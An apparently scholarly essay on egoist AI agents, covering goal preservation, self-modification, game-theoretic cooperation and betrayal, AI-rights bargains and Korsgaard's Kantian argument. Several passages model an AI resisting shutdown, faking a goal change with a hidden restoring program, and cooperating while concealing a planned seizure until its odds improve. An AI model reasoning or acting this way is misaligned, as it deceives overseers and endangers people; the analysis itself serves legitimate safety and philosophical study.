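Dai's post is mainly about how a designer could build a selfish agent, and it describes three ways. The first is to make the agent's utility depend on its own perceptions, as in AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. The second is to write a detailed description of the agent into its goal when creating it, and never change the goal. The third is to build an agent that begins by caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation, until it cares only about itself.

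Dai thinks that agents of the first and third designs would want to change themselves, and tests them with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. In it, a reliable predictor of behaviour tosses a fair coin. On tails, he asks the agent for $100. On heads, he gives the agent $10,000, but only if he predicts that it would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a disposition to pay is worth $4,950 on average. Once the agent has seen tails, paying only costs it money, so agents of these two designs refuse, even though before the toss they would have wanted to be agents that pay.

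The second design avoids this problem. Dai expects an AI of the third design to turn itself into one of the second, by freezing its current values and a description of whom they favour. A person in the same position might instead decide that the narrowing of concern was a mistake, and undo it by returning to the values they had before their first observation, which were not selfish. Dai does not say which response is right. Rewinding leads to universal concern only because the third design starts with it, so an agent that has cared only about its own perceptions from the beginning has no less selfish values to return to.

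Freezing also creates a problem for an egoist, because a fixed description no longer means "me". If the description fits both copies of a duplicated agent, they will cooperate. If it fits only one, the other copy will work for somebody else's welfare. A single agent might also keep its goal but stop being selfish, if retraining changes it so much that the description fits only its earlier self.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski studies which properties of an agent persist when it can modify itself, and calls this persistence "tiling". Demski is concerned with safety, because a safeguard does little good if the AI later has a motive to remove it. Selfish goals that use the word "my" appear to tile badly when an agent expects someone to copy it.

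### Why agents would protect their goals

There is also a general argument that intelligent agents will keep whatever final goals they have. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, discuss a version by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who claimed that goal preservation is a fundamental drive. Miller and colleagues explain the reasoning with a paperclip maximiser that considers switching to thumbtacks. Because it has not yet switched, it judges the two goals by which would lead to more paperclips, so it will nearly always keep the old one. *Preference stability* extends the argument to any other agents the maximiser creates, which it would also want to have similar goals.

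The argument assumes that the agent understands the later effects of a change to its program and cares about later outcomes. An AI that cared only about the present conversation would have no reason to keep its goal from changing after the conversation ended.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Helena Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality gives agents no reason of this kind to keep their goals. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it fails to take the means to a goal it has. Once it has abandoned the goal, it no longer needs to take those means. So there is no moment at which abandoning the goal makes the agent irrational, even if keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it.

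This objection seems weaker when the agent chooses whether to change its goal. If the maximiser has to press a button to rewrite its program, it still wants paperclips while deciding, and it can predict that pressing the button will lead to fewer of them. An agent that chooses whatever it expects to produce the most paperclips will not press it. The objection is stronger for goals that fade without a decision to drop them, as people's goals often do. An AI might also come to reject its goals by reflecting on how it acquired them. Ward considers this possible in principle, but in 2025 knew of no work that had tested AI systems for it.

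The argument for goal preservation applies to an egoist, because a selfish agent that became generous would probably give away things it could have kept. But the egoist's goal is that its own life should go well, and its desires are part of its life. Changing them could therefore make it better off directly, whereas a paperclip maximiser cannot make more paperclips just by coming to enjoy something else.

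### When self-interest recommends giving up self-interest

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) examines a version of rational egoism he calls the self-interest theory. He calls people "never self-denying" if they never do what they believe will be worse for them. This disposition can make their lives worse, even if they never misjudge what is best for them.

One of his examples is Kate, a writer whose strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible. She sometimes works until she collapses from exhaustion and then becomes depressed. She believes that her interests consist in her happiness, so she thinks she is acting against them when she works this hard. But if she cared less about her books, her work would bore her, and she would be less happy overall. She is therefore better off keeping this desire, even though it sometimes makes her do what is worse for her.

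In another example, a man's car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He promises the only other driver a large reward for taking him home, to be paid on arrival. He knows that he never does what will be worse for him, and that paying will be worse for him once he is home, so he knows he will not pay. Because he cannot lie convincingly, the driver can see this too, and leaves him there. It would have been better for him to be trustworthy. But he cannot simply decide to keep the promise because, as Parfit argues, people cannot decide to do something that they know they will not do.

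Parfit did not think these cases refute the self-interest theory. The theory gives people the aim of having a good life, and they can change their motives to achieve it. A rational egoist who could become trustworthy, and would benefit from it, would therefore have most reason to do so. Parfit accepted that the egoist would later do things that are irrational according to the theory. He compared this to a father who faces an armed robber and takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. Threats no longer work on the father, so the robber can only flee. Taking the drug is rational, although what the father does under its influence is not.

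Some people have hoped to use such cases to justify the belief that we should keep our promises even when doing so is worse for us, since on the self-interest theory we should hold that belief. Parfit replied that if the theory is true, the belief is false, because the two contradict each other. If the theory is false, what it implies about which beliefs to hold gives the belief no support. Similarly, a dying man might have good reason to pay a hypnotist to convince him that he is healthy, but this would not make him healthy. The desert case shows that an egoist can have a reason to stop being one, but not that it was wrong to be an egoist.

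### Changing a goal so that others will treat the agent better

Miller and colleagues apply a similar idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They think such an agent should change its utility function only if it expects the change to leave it better off by its current utility function. This usually also requires that the agent care how others will treat it and that others be able to observe its utility function at least partly.

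In one story, a paperclip maximiser's programmers are likely to turn it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would not believe it, since it would break the promise as soon as it could do so safely. It therefore rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and the programmers' desires, and later adds humanity's flourishing. It expects to make more paperclips this way than if the programmers turned it off. When it becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to.

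The same could happen to an egoist. Suppose its utility is simply *S*, how well things go for itself. If it stays selfish, it has a 20% chance of avoiding shutdown, after which it can take 100 units for itself. If it visibly changes its utility to *S* + *O*, where *O* is how well things go for others, its chance rises to 90%, but it will keep 50 units and others will gain 80. By its present standard, changing is worth 0.9 × 50 = 45 and staying selfish is worth 0.2 × 100 = 20, so it changes. Years later, when nobody can shut it down, it considers changing back. That would give it 100 units and others nothing, for a total of 100. By its new standard, the present arrangement is worth 50 + 80 = 130, so it now has the same reason to preserve its concern for others that the argument for goal preservation gives any agent to preserve its goals.

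The agent made the change for purely selfish reasons, but the resulting agent is no longer an egoist. If it now wants others to do well even when it gains nothing, their welfare is one of its final goals. The fact that it came to care about others only to save itself explains the origin of this goal but doesn't make its content selfish.

The agent would do even better by its original standard if it could fake the change. Miller and colleagues suggest that it might really change but hide a program that later restores the old goal. Other agents would know this and demand evidence that is hard to fake. The changed agent would also fear such a program and use resources to search its own code for one. Both make a genuine change less attractive. Ward lists techniques for interpreting an AI's goals among the open problems, so others probably could not verify the change in current AI systems.

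An egoist could benefit from giving itself hostile preferences, just as it could from giving itself benevolent ones. Miller and colleagues quote Omohundro's suggestion that an agent might add a desire for revenge, even when taking revenge would leave it worse off, so that others are afraid to attack it. An agent negotiating over how to split $100 could give itself a strong aversion to accepting less than $80, and the other party would probably give in. If both agents did this, they would get nothing. A publicly known commitment to carry out threats would also make an agent more effective at blackmail.

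Complete honesty may not benefit an AGI either. Miller and colleagues imagine an AGI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one, and raids just the fields if it cannot tell which it faces. If everyone knows that the AGI cannot lie, it will announce when the castle is strong, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. If the AGI loses ten units when the castle is destroyed and three when the fields are raided, an honest AGI loses five on average, while an AGI that everyone knows might lie loses three.

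Repeated goal changes can also leave an agent with a goal it would have rejected at the start. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts a goal that values both products equally. A powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree, because peace would allow many more thumbtacks. The former paperclip maximiser now wants there to be no paperclips, although it judged each change to be an improvement at the time. It could have guarded against this by also making itself unwilling, when it first changed its goal, to accept any later change that would be a loss by the standard of its original goal.

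Miller and colleagues expect AGIs' goals to change most when many AGIs with the same technology compete for the resources they need to survive, slightly weaker ones die, and the AGIs cannot agree to limit the competition. Any agent that kept much of its original goal would lose to one that had given up a little more to win allies or deter enemies. The survivors might end up with nearly the same utility function, whatever their original goals. By contrast, an AGI that quickly became much more powerful than everyone else would not need to care how others treated it, so it would have no reason of this kind to change its goal. Miller and colleagues accept the orthogonality thesis in full for that case.

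## When self-interest gives a reason to cooperate, and when it stops

An egoist that needs other people has to bargain with them, and sooner or later it will be able to gain by breaking a bargain. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes discussed this problem in Part I of *Leviathan* (1651). He imagined a "Foole" who admits that people make covenants and that breaking one is called injustice, but asks why he should keep a covenant when breaking it would be better for him. The Foole suspects that injustice is most reasonable when he gains enough from it to disregard even "the power of other men".

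The Foole reasons from self-interest, as Hobbes did. *The Fool's Heart and Hobbes' Head*, a commentary on the passage, finds very little separating their views. Hobbes answered that people survive by joining with others for defence. Someone who breaks covenants and thinks it reasonable to do so can stay in such a group only while its members misjudge him, which is luck he cannot count on. This answer assumes that the Foole needs the group and that its members will probably find him out. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show what happens when either assumption fails.

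### What a broken bargain costs

Suppose two traders must each decide whether to keep their side of a deal (cooperate) or cheat (defect). The first number in each cell is the payoff to the trader on the left.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The traders are in the same position as the two copies of a selfish agent that competed for resources. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two egoists get 1 each when cooperating would have given them 3 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the traders meet only once and nobody else hears about it, the Foole seems to be right.

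Now suppose they meet again and again. Each cooperates until the other defects, and from then on always defects. A trader cares less about later payoffs, by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9, one unit in the next round is worth 0.9 now, and one unit in the round after that is worth 0.81. Cooperating forever is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

Defecting brings 5 at once and 1 in every later round, which is worth

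5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

An egoist that values the next round at least half as much as the present one therefore has no reason to cheat. The threat to retaliate is credible, because a trader who expects the other to defect forever can do no better than to defect too.

The discount factor also reflects the chance that the relationship will end. An agent that cares about the future as much as the present would still have a discount factor of 0.4, and would cheat, if there were a 60% chance after each round that it would never meet this partner again. If both traders know which round is the last, they will defect in it because nobody can retaliate afterwards. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning works back to the first. Even patient traders with no last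 round may fail to cooperate, because a trader who expects the other to cheat has good reason to cheat too.

Hobbes relied more on enforcement than on repetition. In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, the chapter of *Leviathan* in which the Foole appears, he held that covenants become valid only once a civil power can make people keep them. In another chapter, he wrote that "covenants without the sword are but words". For the two traders, any fine above 2 would be enough to deter cheating, since cheating a cooperator would then bring less than 3. A fine works even on strangers who will never meet again, but only if neither is strong enough to defy the court.

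### When one side can take everything

As Hobbes argued in *Leviathan*, nobody is naturally strong enough to be safe from others, because the weakest person can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. An AI with copies running in many places might be much less vulnerable to a plot.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, so lasting cooperation is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. The agent can also try once to seize everything. Success is worth 50, and failure leaves it with nothing. If its chance of success is *p*, attacking is worth 50*p*, which is more than cooperation is worth when *p* exceeds 30/50 = 0.6. An agent that reliably cooperates when its chance of success is 59% will therefore attack when that chance rises to 61%, even though its goals are the same and the other side has done nothing to provoke it.

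The threshold of 0.6 depends on the numbers I chose for trade, the prize and failure, and changing one of them can change the threshold a lot.

| Change to the example | Value of cooperating | Attack pays if its chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0.6 |
| Trade brings 1.5 per round instead of 3 | 15 | 0.3 |
| Failure leads to lasting mutual defection, worth 10 | 30 | 0.5 |
| The fighting destroys half the prize, leaving 25 | 30 | Never pays |
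| The discount factor is 0.95 and the prize is still 50 | 60 | Never pays |

In the last row, patience is a safeguard only because the prize has a fixed value. Suppose instead that the agent seizes land or power stations that yield 5 per round forever. At a discount factor of 0.9, this yield is worth 50, as before. A more patient agent values the future yield more highly, just as it does future trade, so however patient the agent is, it attacks whenever its odds are better than 3/5.

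The example also assumes that the chance of success stays the same. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, expect that when two agents with conflicting goals differ greatly in intelligence, the more intelligent one will typically get its way. An AI that keeps improving should therefore expect its chances to rise. Suppose its chance of success is 65% now and will be 90% next round. Attacking now is worth 0.65 × 50 = 32.5. Cooperating once more and then attacking is worth 3 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 50 = 43.5, so the agent cooperates this round, and an observer would see no sign of the planned attack.

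The weaker side may foresee this. If people expect to cooperate for ten rounds and then lose everything, cooperation is worth about 19.5 to them instead of 30. If they could also attack first for a prize of 50, they would do so with a 40% chance of success. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides might be better off if the rising power could promise not to use its strength later, but nobody could hold it to the promise.

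### An agent that wants the other side to lose

Retaliation works on an egoist because it takes away something the egoist wants. It does not deter a hostile agent, such as a trader whose payoff is minus whatever the other trader gets. This trader scores −3 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect, so it prefers the mutual defection that retaliation would bring. Cooperating forever is worth −3/(1 − δ) to it, while defecting now and facing retaliation is worth −δ/(1 − δ), which is higher for every possible discount factor δ.

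No other bargain between these two would work either, since whatever one gains the other loses. People could deter such an agent only by threatening to make themselves better off, which they would presumably have done already if they knew how. The agent might still keep its word to one person to hurt others more, or to put itself in a position to do more harm later.

A mildly hostile agent can still be a trading partner. If it values its own payoff minus *k* times the other's, the same derivation as before shows that it cooperates when

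δ ≥ (2 + 3k)/(4 + k).

The required discount factor is 0.5 for an egoist, whose *k* is zero, and about 0.78 when *k* is one half. It reaches 1 when *k* is one, so an agent that minds the other's gain as much as it enjoys its own won't cooperate, however patient it is. Concern for the other trader lowers the requirement, to about 0.44 for a self-favouring agent that gives the other a tenth of the weight it gives itself.

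### Becoming someone others can trust

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier tried to answer the Foole without relying on repeated dealings or a court. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he compared two kinds of agent that may want exactly the same things but pursue them differently. A *straightforward maximiser* always does whatever is best for it, given what it expects others to do. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with those it expects to cooperate, if the result is reasonably fair and benefits it, and defects against everyone else.

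If everyone could see everyone else's disposition, constrained maximisers would clearly do better. They would get 3 from each other, and nobody would cooperate with a straightforward maximiser, who would always get 1. Gauthier's more realistic case is one in which people can partly see each other's dispositions. Suppose a fraction *r* of the population are constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *m*. When one meets a straightforward maximiser, it misreads the other and gets cheated with probability *e*. In all other cases both sides defect. With the traders' payoffs, the average results are:

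- Constrained maximiser: r(1 + 2m) + (1 − r)(1 − e) = 1 + 2rm − (1 − r)e
- Straightforward maximiser: r(1 + 4e) + (1 − r) = 1 + 4re

The constrained maximiser does better when

m/e > 2 + (1 − r)/(2r).

If half the population are constrained, constraint does better only when recognition is more than 2.5 times as likely as misreading. With recognition (*m*) at 0.8 and misreading (*e*) at 0.2, the constrained maximiser averages 1.7 and the straightforward one 1.4. If *e* rises to 0.4, the averages become 1.6 and 1.8, and constraint is the worse strategy. When only a tenth of the population are constrained, the ratio has to exceed 6.5, so it is hard for constraint to become established when few people practise it.

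Gauthier thought that if it is rational to have this disposition, it is also rational to act on it. Parfit rejected this inference, using the example of a father who rationally takes a drug that makes him behave irrationally. Even if Gauthier is right, an agent would do better by appearing constrained and cheating when it could. Greater intelligence might make agents better at detecting this pretence, but it would also make them better at pretending, so it could raise or lower the ratio of *m* to *e*.

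### Programs that read each other's code

Computer programs may be able to recognise each other more reliably. Moshe Tennenholtz, a computer scientist, introduced the idea of *program equilibrium* in 2004. Each player submits a program, which can read the other player's program before choosing a move. If both players submit the same program, one that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against anything else, both get 3. A player who submits a different program faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Two egoists can therefore cooperate even in a single round.

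An exact match is a fragile test, since a program with one extra space in it would fail. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot that cooperates if and only if it can find a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other even if their code differs, and even though each one's choice depends on the other's. The proof uses a theorem of the logician Martin Löb. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. If the statement that both FairBots cooperate were provable, each would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both FairBots cooperate. Each FairBot can then find that proof, so both cooperate.

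In practice, an agent would have to show that the code it reveals is the code it runs, and others would have to be able to predict its behaviour from that code. Everitt and colleagues mention that an agent could change its goals so that it always honoured contracts, but it would have the same trouble as the reformed paperclip maximiser in proving that it had done so. People have no source code to show, so highly transparent AI systems might find it easier to make agreements with each other than with us.

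Barasz and colleagues also designed PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself but defects against a program that cooperates with everybody, because that program never retaliates.

### Those with nothing to bargain with

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume considered a similar case, in which rational creatures lived among us but were too weak ever to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them nothing as a matter of justice. An egoist lacks the humane feeling Hume relied on, so it would have no reason to treat them well. Gauthier accepted that a morality based on mutual benefit leaves out animals and people born with severe disabilities. Many critics conclude from this that such a theory cannot be the whole of morality.

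Those who have something to offer may still get a poor deal. Suppose a stronger trader announces that it will cheat every second round, and that it will cheat forever if the weaker one ever defects. The stronger trader then averages 4 per round and the weaker one 1.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the weaker trader does best to accept, because it would get only 1 per round if it refused. Repeated play can therefore sustain this unequal arrangement as well as it sustains equal shares.

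Gauthier tried to exclude such bargains by requiring that nobody start bargaining with gains from having made others worse off. He argued that people forced into a bad bargain will stop complying when the force is gone. This gives a strong agent a reason to be fair only if it expects to become weaker, or expects that keeping others obedient will take a lot of effort.

### Offering AI a bargain

Several recent proposals would nevertheless base relations with AI on mutual advantage. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from present law, under which companies own their AI systems and may delete or retrain them. They model humanity and an AGI with different goals as two players. Each can leave the other alone or attack, aiming to disempower it permanently. The payoffs are those of the two traders multiplied by a thousand, so both sides attack.

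A treaty would not help, since no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein instead want to give AGIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. An AGI could then trade a vaccine formula for computing time, and courts could enforce each small deal. In their model, each trade gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it would have got from a surprise attack.

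Their calculation leaves out discounting, which they say would generally only increase the number of trades required. But with a constant discount factor, even endless trade has a finite value. With a factor of 0.9 per trade, that value is 30, and it exceeds 5,000 only if the factor is above 0.9994. Frequent trade makes this requirement easier to meet. With one trade a day, the agent would have to value next year a little over 80% as much as this year, and with several trades a day it could be less patient. A greater difficulty is that seized resources might keep producing income, and patience would then make the attack more valuable too.

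Salib and Goldstein also acknowledge that mutual attack remains a stable outcome after the reform. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to an agent, it should still attack unless it thinks the other side is at least 50% likely to be peaceful, because trading with an attacker leaves it with nothing. They therefore suggest that people show they mean to cooperate by granting the rights early, while they could still dominate AI systems and have something to lose by sharing with them.

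Most of Salib and Goldstein's other suggestions can be read as attempts to change a number in the seizure example. Defensive technology would lower the agent's chance of success. A system that crippled the production of advanced chips after an attack would shrink the prize. If it halved the prize to 25, even an agent certain to win would be no better off attacking. However, an AI with property could improve its chances by buying weapons, influence or computing power. They would impose legal duties to prevent this, but somebody would have to be able to enforce those duties.

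Salib and Goldstein also think that trade could remain valuable after AI systems surpass people at everything. Their example is a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Doing so would cost her $500 in lost work, so she pays a slower accountant $300. An AI that was short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers and keep the chips for its own goals. But if it were short of energy, people would be using up what it most needed. They accept that the AI would then do better to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

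Peace might also leave people with very little. In another of their examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side expects 40% from fighting, so each prefers any settlement that gives it more. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 95%, it expects 76% from a war and people expect 4%. A settlement is still possible, but the AI will reject any that leaves people more than 24%.

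In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) proposes a "Synthetic Social Contract" that would make deleting a digital agent a crime and give the agent ownership of its weights and the computing resources it needs. She thinks an AI would want to take over mainly because people can turn it off. These rights might remove that motive, but an egoist with a 70% chance of winning 50 would attack even if it felt perfectly safe. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a promise not to shut AI systems down would be credible on its own, since people would lose something by keeping it and gain little.

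Sekatskaya gives two further reasons why an AI would stay loyal. Other AI systems would help to stop a rebel, and all of them would depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. The first holds as long as the other systems would not gain more by joining the rebel. The second may be temporary, since Sekatskaya allows that robots might eventually do all the physical work. She does not claim that the contract would guarantee peace.

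Making deletion a crime could also weaken the off-switch, a safeguard that lowers an AI's chance of success. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that rights for AI need not rule out switching it off. Human rights often conflict, and courts have decades of experience in balancing them, so the law could balance an AI's rights against human safety. In the seizure example, the safeguard depends on the switch still working when people need it.

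### An armistice or a peace

*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) also seeks stable cooperation between people and AGIs, but proposes basing it on social norms and moral reasons as well as self-interest. It cites Kant's distinction between an armistice, which the parties keep out of prudence, and a true peace, which they have a duty to keep. An egoist can offer only an armistice. This may be enough for a long time, as it is for the barista whose gangster customer always pays, but the egoist still gives the other side's interests no weight of their own.

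Giving some weight to the other side's welfare would help, though perhaps less than one might hope. Suppose the agent is certain to seize the prize of 50 if it attacks, leaving the other side with nothing, while cooperation would give each side 30. If the agent counts the other side's welfare at *w* times its own, cooperation is worth 30 + 30*w* to it, so it refrains from attacking only if *w* is at least two thirds. An agent that cared a tenth as much about others as about itself would attack. Even an agent that cared equally about both would attack if the prize were worth more than 60.

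Treating people as ends in themselves, in Kant's sense, limits what one may do to them without their consent, however much one would gain, so it requires more than giving their welfare a large weight. An egoist may have good reason to respect that limit while it needs them, but it loses that reason once it can safely do without them.

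## The Kantian argument that a rational agent must value others

Kant held that every rational agent has grounds to respect others, whether or not it needs them. His Formula of Humanity commands agents, whatever they want, to treat humanity in themselves and in anyone else "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". Christine Korsgaard (2021) explains in *Valuing Our Humanity* that Kant identified humanity with the capacity to determine one's ends through rational choice, not with membership of the human species. A machine with this capacity would therefore be both bound and protected by the formula.

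Korsgaard has offered the most discussed modern version of the argument for Kant's formula. She begins with the agent's own ends and does not assume that anyone else matters, so an egoist cannot dismiss the argument just by saying "I don't care about others."

### From a piece of chocolate to the value of humanity

Korsgaard first published the argument in 1986 and developed it in a series of lectures, *The Sources of Normativity*, which came out as a book in 1996. Philosophers call it the regress argument, because it traces the worth of an end back to whatever that worth depends on. In outline, it runs as follows:

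1. I act for the sake of ends.
2. I take those ends to be worth pursuing.
3. Their worth depends on my choosing them.
4. So I must value my power to choose.
5. So I must value that power wherever it occurs.

Kahn (2023), in *Korsgaard's Expanded Regress Argument*, illustrates the regress with a woman who decides to eat a piece of chocolate. In deciding, she treats eating it as good. But eating chocolate isn't always good, so something must make it good now. Her wanting it is part of what does, but it isn't enough, since a man with gout may want red meat that will make him ill. The chocolate must also contribute to her happiness. Kant thought that happiness is good only if the person deserves it, which requires a good will. Korsgaard understands a good will as the capacity for rational choice, successfully exercised, and the regress ends there. By treating the chocolate as good, the woman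 has treated her own capacity for rational choice as unconditionally good.

In her lectures, Korsgaard reaches the same point by another route. People can step back from an impulse and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. To answer, they rely on a practical identity, a description under which they value themselves, such as being a parent or a citizen. A person can give up any one of these identities, but someone who gave up all of them would have no reasons left and could not act. Korsgaard argues that we need such identities because we are human, so acting on any of them involves valuing our humanity. In her words, "you must endorse your own humanity if you are to act at all".

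### Are an agent's ends worth pursuing?

The second step is open to dispute. Kahn notes two rival views, that agents see their ends as good but perhaps not objectively good, and that they need not see them as good at all. On Korsgaard's view, a man who says that he knows his end is bad and doesn't care must be confused or lying. That is a strong claim to make about everyone who says such things. Gibbard's coherent Caligula could say that he wants people to suffer but doesn't claim that their suffering is good.

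Korsgaard's defence is that anyone who acts takes himself to be guided by reason, and that reason directs us to what is objectively good. A follower of Hume would reply that reason guides Caligula only in choosing the means to his ends. The egoist can reply more mildly that its ends are good *for it*, which is all it needs to pursue them, without claiming that they are good absolutely.

The third step, that the worth of ends depends on our choosing them, conflicts with the view of philosophers such as Parfit, who thought that agony is bad because of what it is like. Korsgaard argues that even if things had value independently of us, we would have no way to detect it. As Kahn puts it, there are no Geiger counters for goodness. Korsgaard holds that the painfulness of pain consists in our inclination to fight the sensation. She points out that lying down can make a pain less horrible without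 changing the sensation. Parfit could accept this and still say that the whole condition, including the struggle, is bad whether or not anyone has chosen to avoid it.

If Parfit is right, the regress argument fails at this step, but that doesn't help the egoist, because other people's agony would then give it reasons directly.

### Must the source of value be valuable?

Even if our choices make things valuable, it may not follow that the power to choose is valuable. Erkan (2025), in *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value*, discusses three critics who doubt this inference. Rae Langton points out that people who paint things blue need not be blue, and that chicken manure can produce good roses. A chooser might likewise confer value without having any.

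Andrea Sangiovanni thinks that Korsgaard confuses what valuing is with what makes something valuable. Perhaps valuing a concert means endorsing, on reflection, the idea of going to it. A listener's reason for going can still be the music, and her power of endorsement need not be part of that reason.

Paul Guyer questions where the regress stops. If the reason to value rational agency is that one must do so to be an agent, somebody can ask why they should care about being an agent. Answering that agency is valuable in itself would assume the kind of value the argument was meant to establish. Guyer himself reads Kant as holding that freedom has absolute value from the start, which we discover rather than create. That may be true, but it offers no argument to an egoist who sees no value in other people's freedom.

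In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard accepts that she need not defend the general claim that whatever is a condition of all value must itself be valuable. She now relies on what it means to value a person, which is to treat the objects of that person's interests or choices as worth promoting, or at least worth leaving alone. People treat their own interests as worth acting on simply because the interests are theirs, and in doing so they value themselves.

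This answers the point about manure, since roses do not show that anyone values manure in the way Korsgaard describes. But it applies only to ends that an agent pursues because they are its own interests, and someone who restores a wetland may do so for the sake of the birds. An egoist does pursue its own interests in this way and will readily agree that it values itself, so only the last step of the argument challenges its egoism.

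An agent that does not value itself raises a different problem. Erkan describes a severely depressed woman to whom nothing seems valuable, including her own life. On Korsgaard's account, nothing is then valuable for her, and a world with only such people in it would contain no values. Most of us would say her life matters whatever she thinks of it. Korsgaard's argument also gives her no basis for valuing other people, because it extends to them the value an agent places on herself, and she places none on herself.

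### From my agency to yours

The obvious way to argue from valuing one's own capacity for choice to valuing everyone's is to appeal to consistency. In Kahn's reconstruction, the woman with the chocolate values her capacity simply as a capacity for choice, not as the capacity of someone who likes coffee, so she must value it in others too.

But valuing something *as mine* differs from valuing it as a coffee drinker's. An egoist can consistently value "my agency", as the duplicated programs each consistently valued "my resources". Korsgaard agrees. Consistency can make me admit that your humanity gives you reasons, just as mine gives me reasons, but it does not make your reasons mine. She says the same criticism applies to arguments by Thomas Nagel and Alan Gewirth. She adds that even if consistency did require me to treat you well, I would owe this to myself, whereas a moral duty to treat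 you well is supposed to be owed to you.

According to Guyer, having the power to create values does not require an agent to create only values that are compatible with other people's. Someone could define a rational agent as one that respects this limit, but that would assume what Korsgaard needs to prove.

An agent could also value only the members of a group, instead of only itself. Korsgaard has extended her argument to animals. She argues that people who avoid suffering treat an interest they share with animals as important. Kahn replies that people might value their animal nature only as the animal nature of a rational being. Korsgaard thinks nobody could say this sincerely. She asks us to imagine that we are about to lose our reason and can decide beforehand whether someone will torture us afterwards. Kahn is less sure. When he asks his students whether they should fear torture that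 will follow the loss of all their memories, only a handful say yes.

An AI could make a similar exception and value the power of choice only in software, or only in minds above some level of ability. The restriction seems arbitrary, but the AI could adopt it without contradicting itself.

### Can reasons be private?

Because consistency is not enough, Korsgaard argues that reasons were never private. She models her argument on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument against a private language. Suppose someone uses "S" to name a sensation that he could not, even in principle, describe to anyone else. If S is just whatever makes him feel like saying "S", he can never apply the word wrongly, and a word that nobody can misapply has no meaning. Korsgaard argues that reasons work the same way. To call something a reason is to say that one ought to act on it, and this requires someone who lays down a rule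 and someone who could break it.

She then describes how hard it is to keep other people's reasons out of your own thinking. If someone tells you to picture a yellow spot, you will probably picture one before you can decide not to. If someone calls your name in the street, you can walk on, but you will feel that you are ignoring them. When a student and a teacher look for a time to meet, they seem to decide together. It would be strange to describe each as calculating privately and then announcing the result.

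Korsgaard's most important case is a person who is tormenting a stranger. The stranger says, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" The tormentor realises that he would resent it and would think the other person was obliged to stop. But if he could create that obligation just by being a person, so can the stranger. He might answer that his own case is different because he is himself. Korsgaard thinks this answer would succeed only if he heard the stranger's words as mere noise, because by understanding them he has already admitted that he and the stranger are both people.

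This seems to overstate what understanding another person's words commits an agent to. A codebreaker who reads an enemy general's order to retreat knows what it means but has no reason to retreat. A torturer may understand a plea equally well. In fact, to know whom to hurt, a hostile agent has to recognise that others are subjects who can suffer.

The comparison with language also supports a weaker conclusion than Korsgaard draws. She says people could have personal languages, as long as others could in principle learn them. An egoist's reasons pass that test, because anyone can understand why it wants the last spare processor. Others can also discuss with the egoist who is likely to get the processor, and they may all agree on every point while each still wants it.

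Korsgaard anticipates the objection that she has only described human psychology, in that we find it hard to resist each other's demands. She tries to answer it by appealing to resentment, which involves the thought that somebody has done wrong. But an agent might dislike interference without resenting it. If someone asked how it would like to be tormented, it could truthfully answer that it would dislike this very much and would try to prevent it.

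### Citizens of a kingdom of ends

Korsgaard returned to the problem in *Valuing Our Humanity* by distinguishing two ways of valuing humanity. One is to prize it as a property. Someone who prizes her intelligence may practise mathematics and avoid drugs that damage the brain, and it at least seems possible for her not to care about anyone else's intelligence. The other is to treat humanity as a standing, like citizenship. Someone who claims the right to vote because she is a citizen cannot say that, as far as she is concerned, her neighbour's citizenship does not carry the same right.

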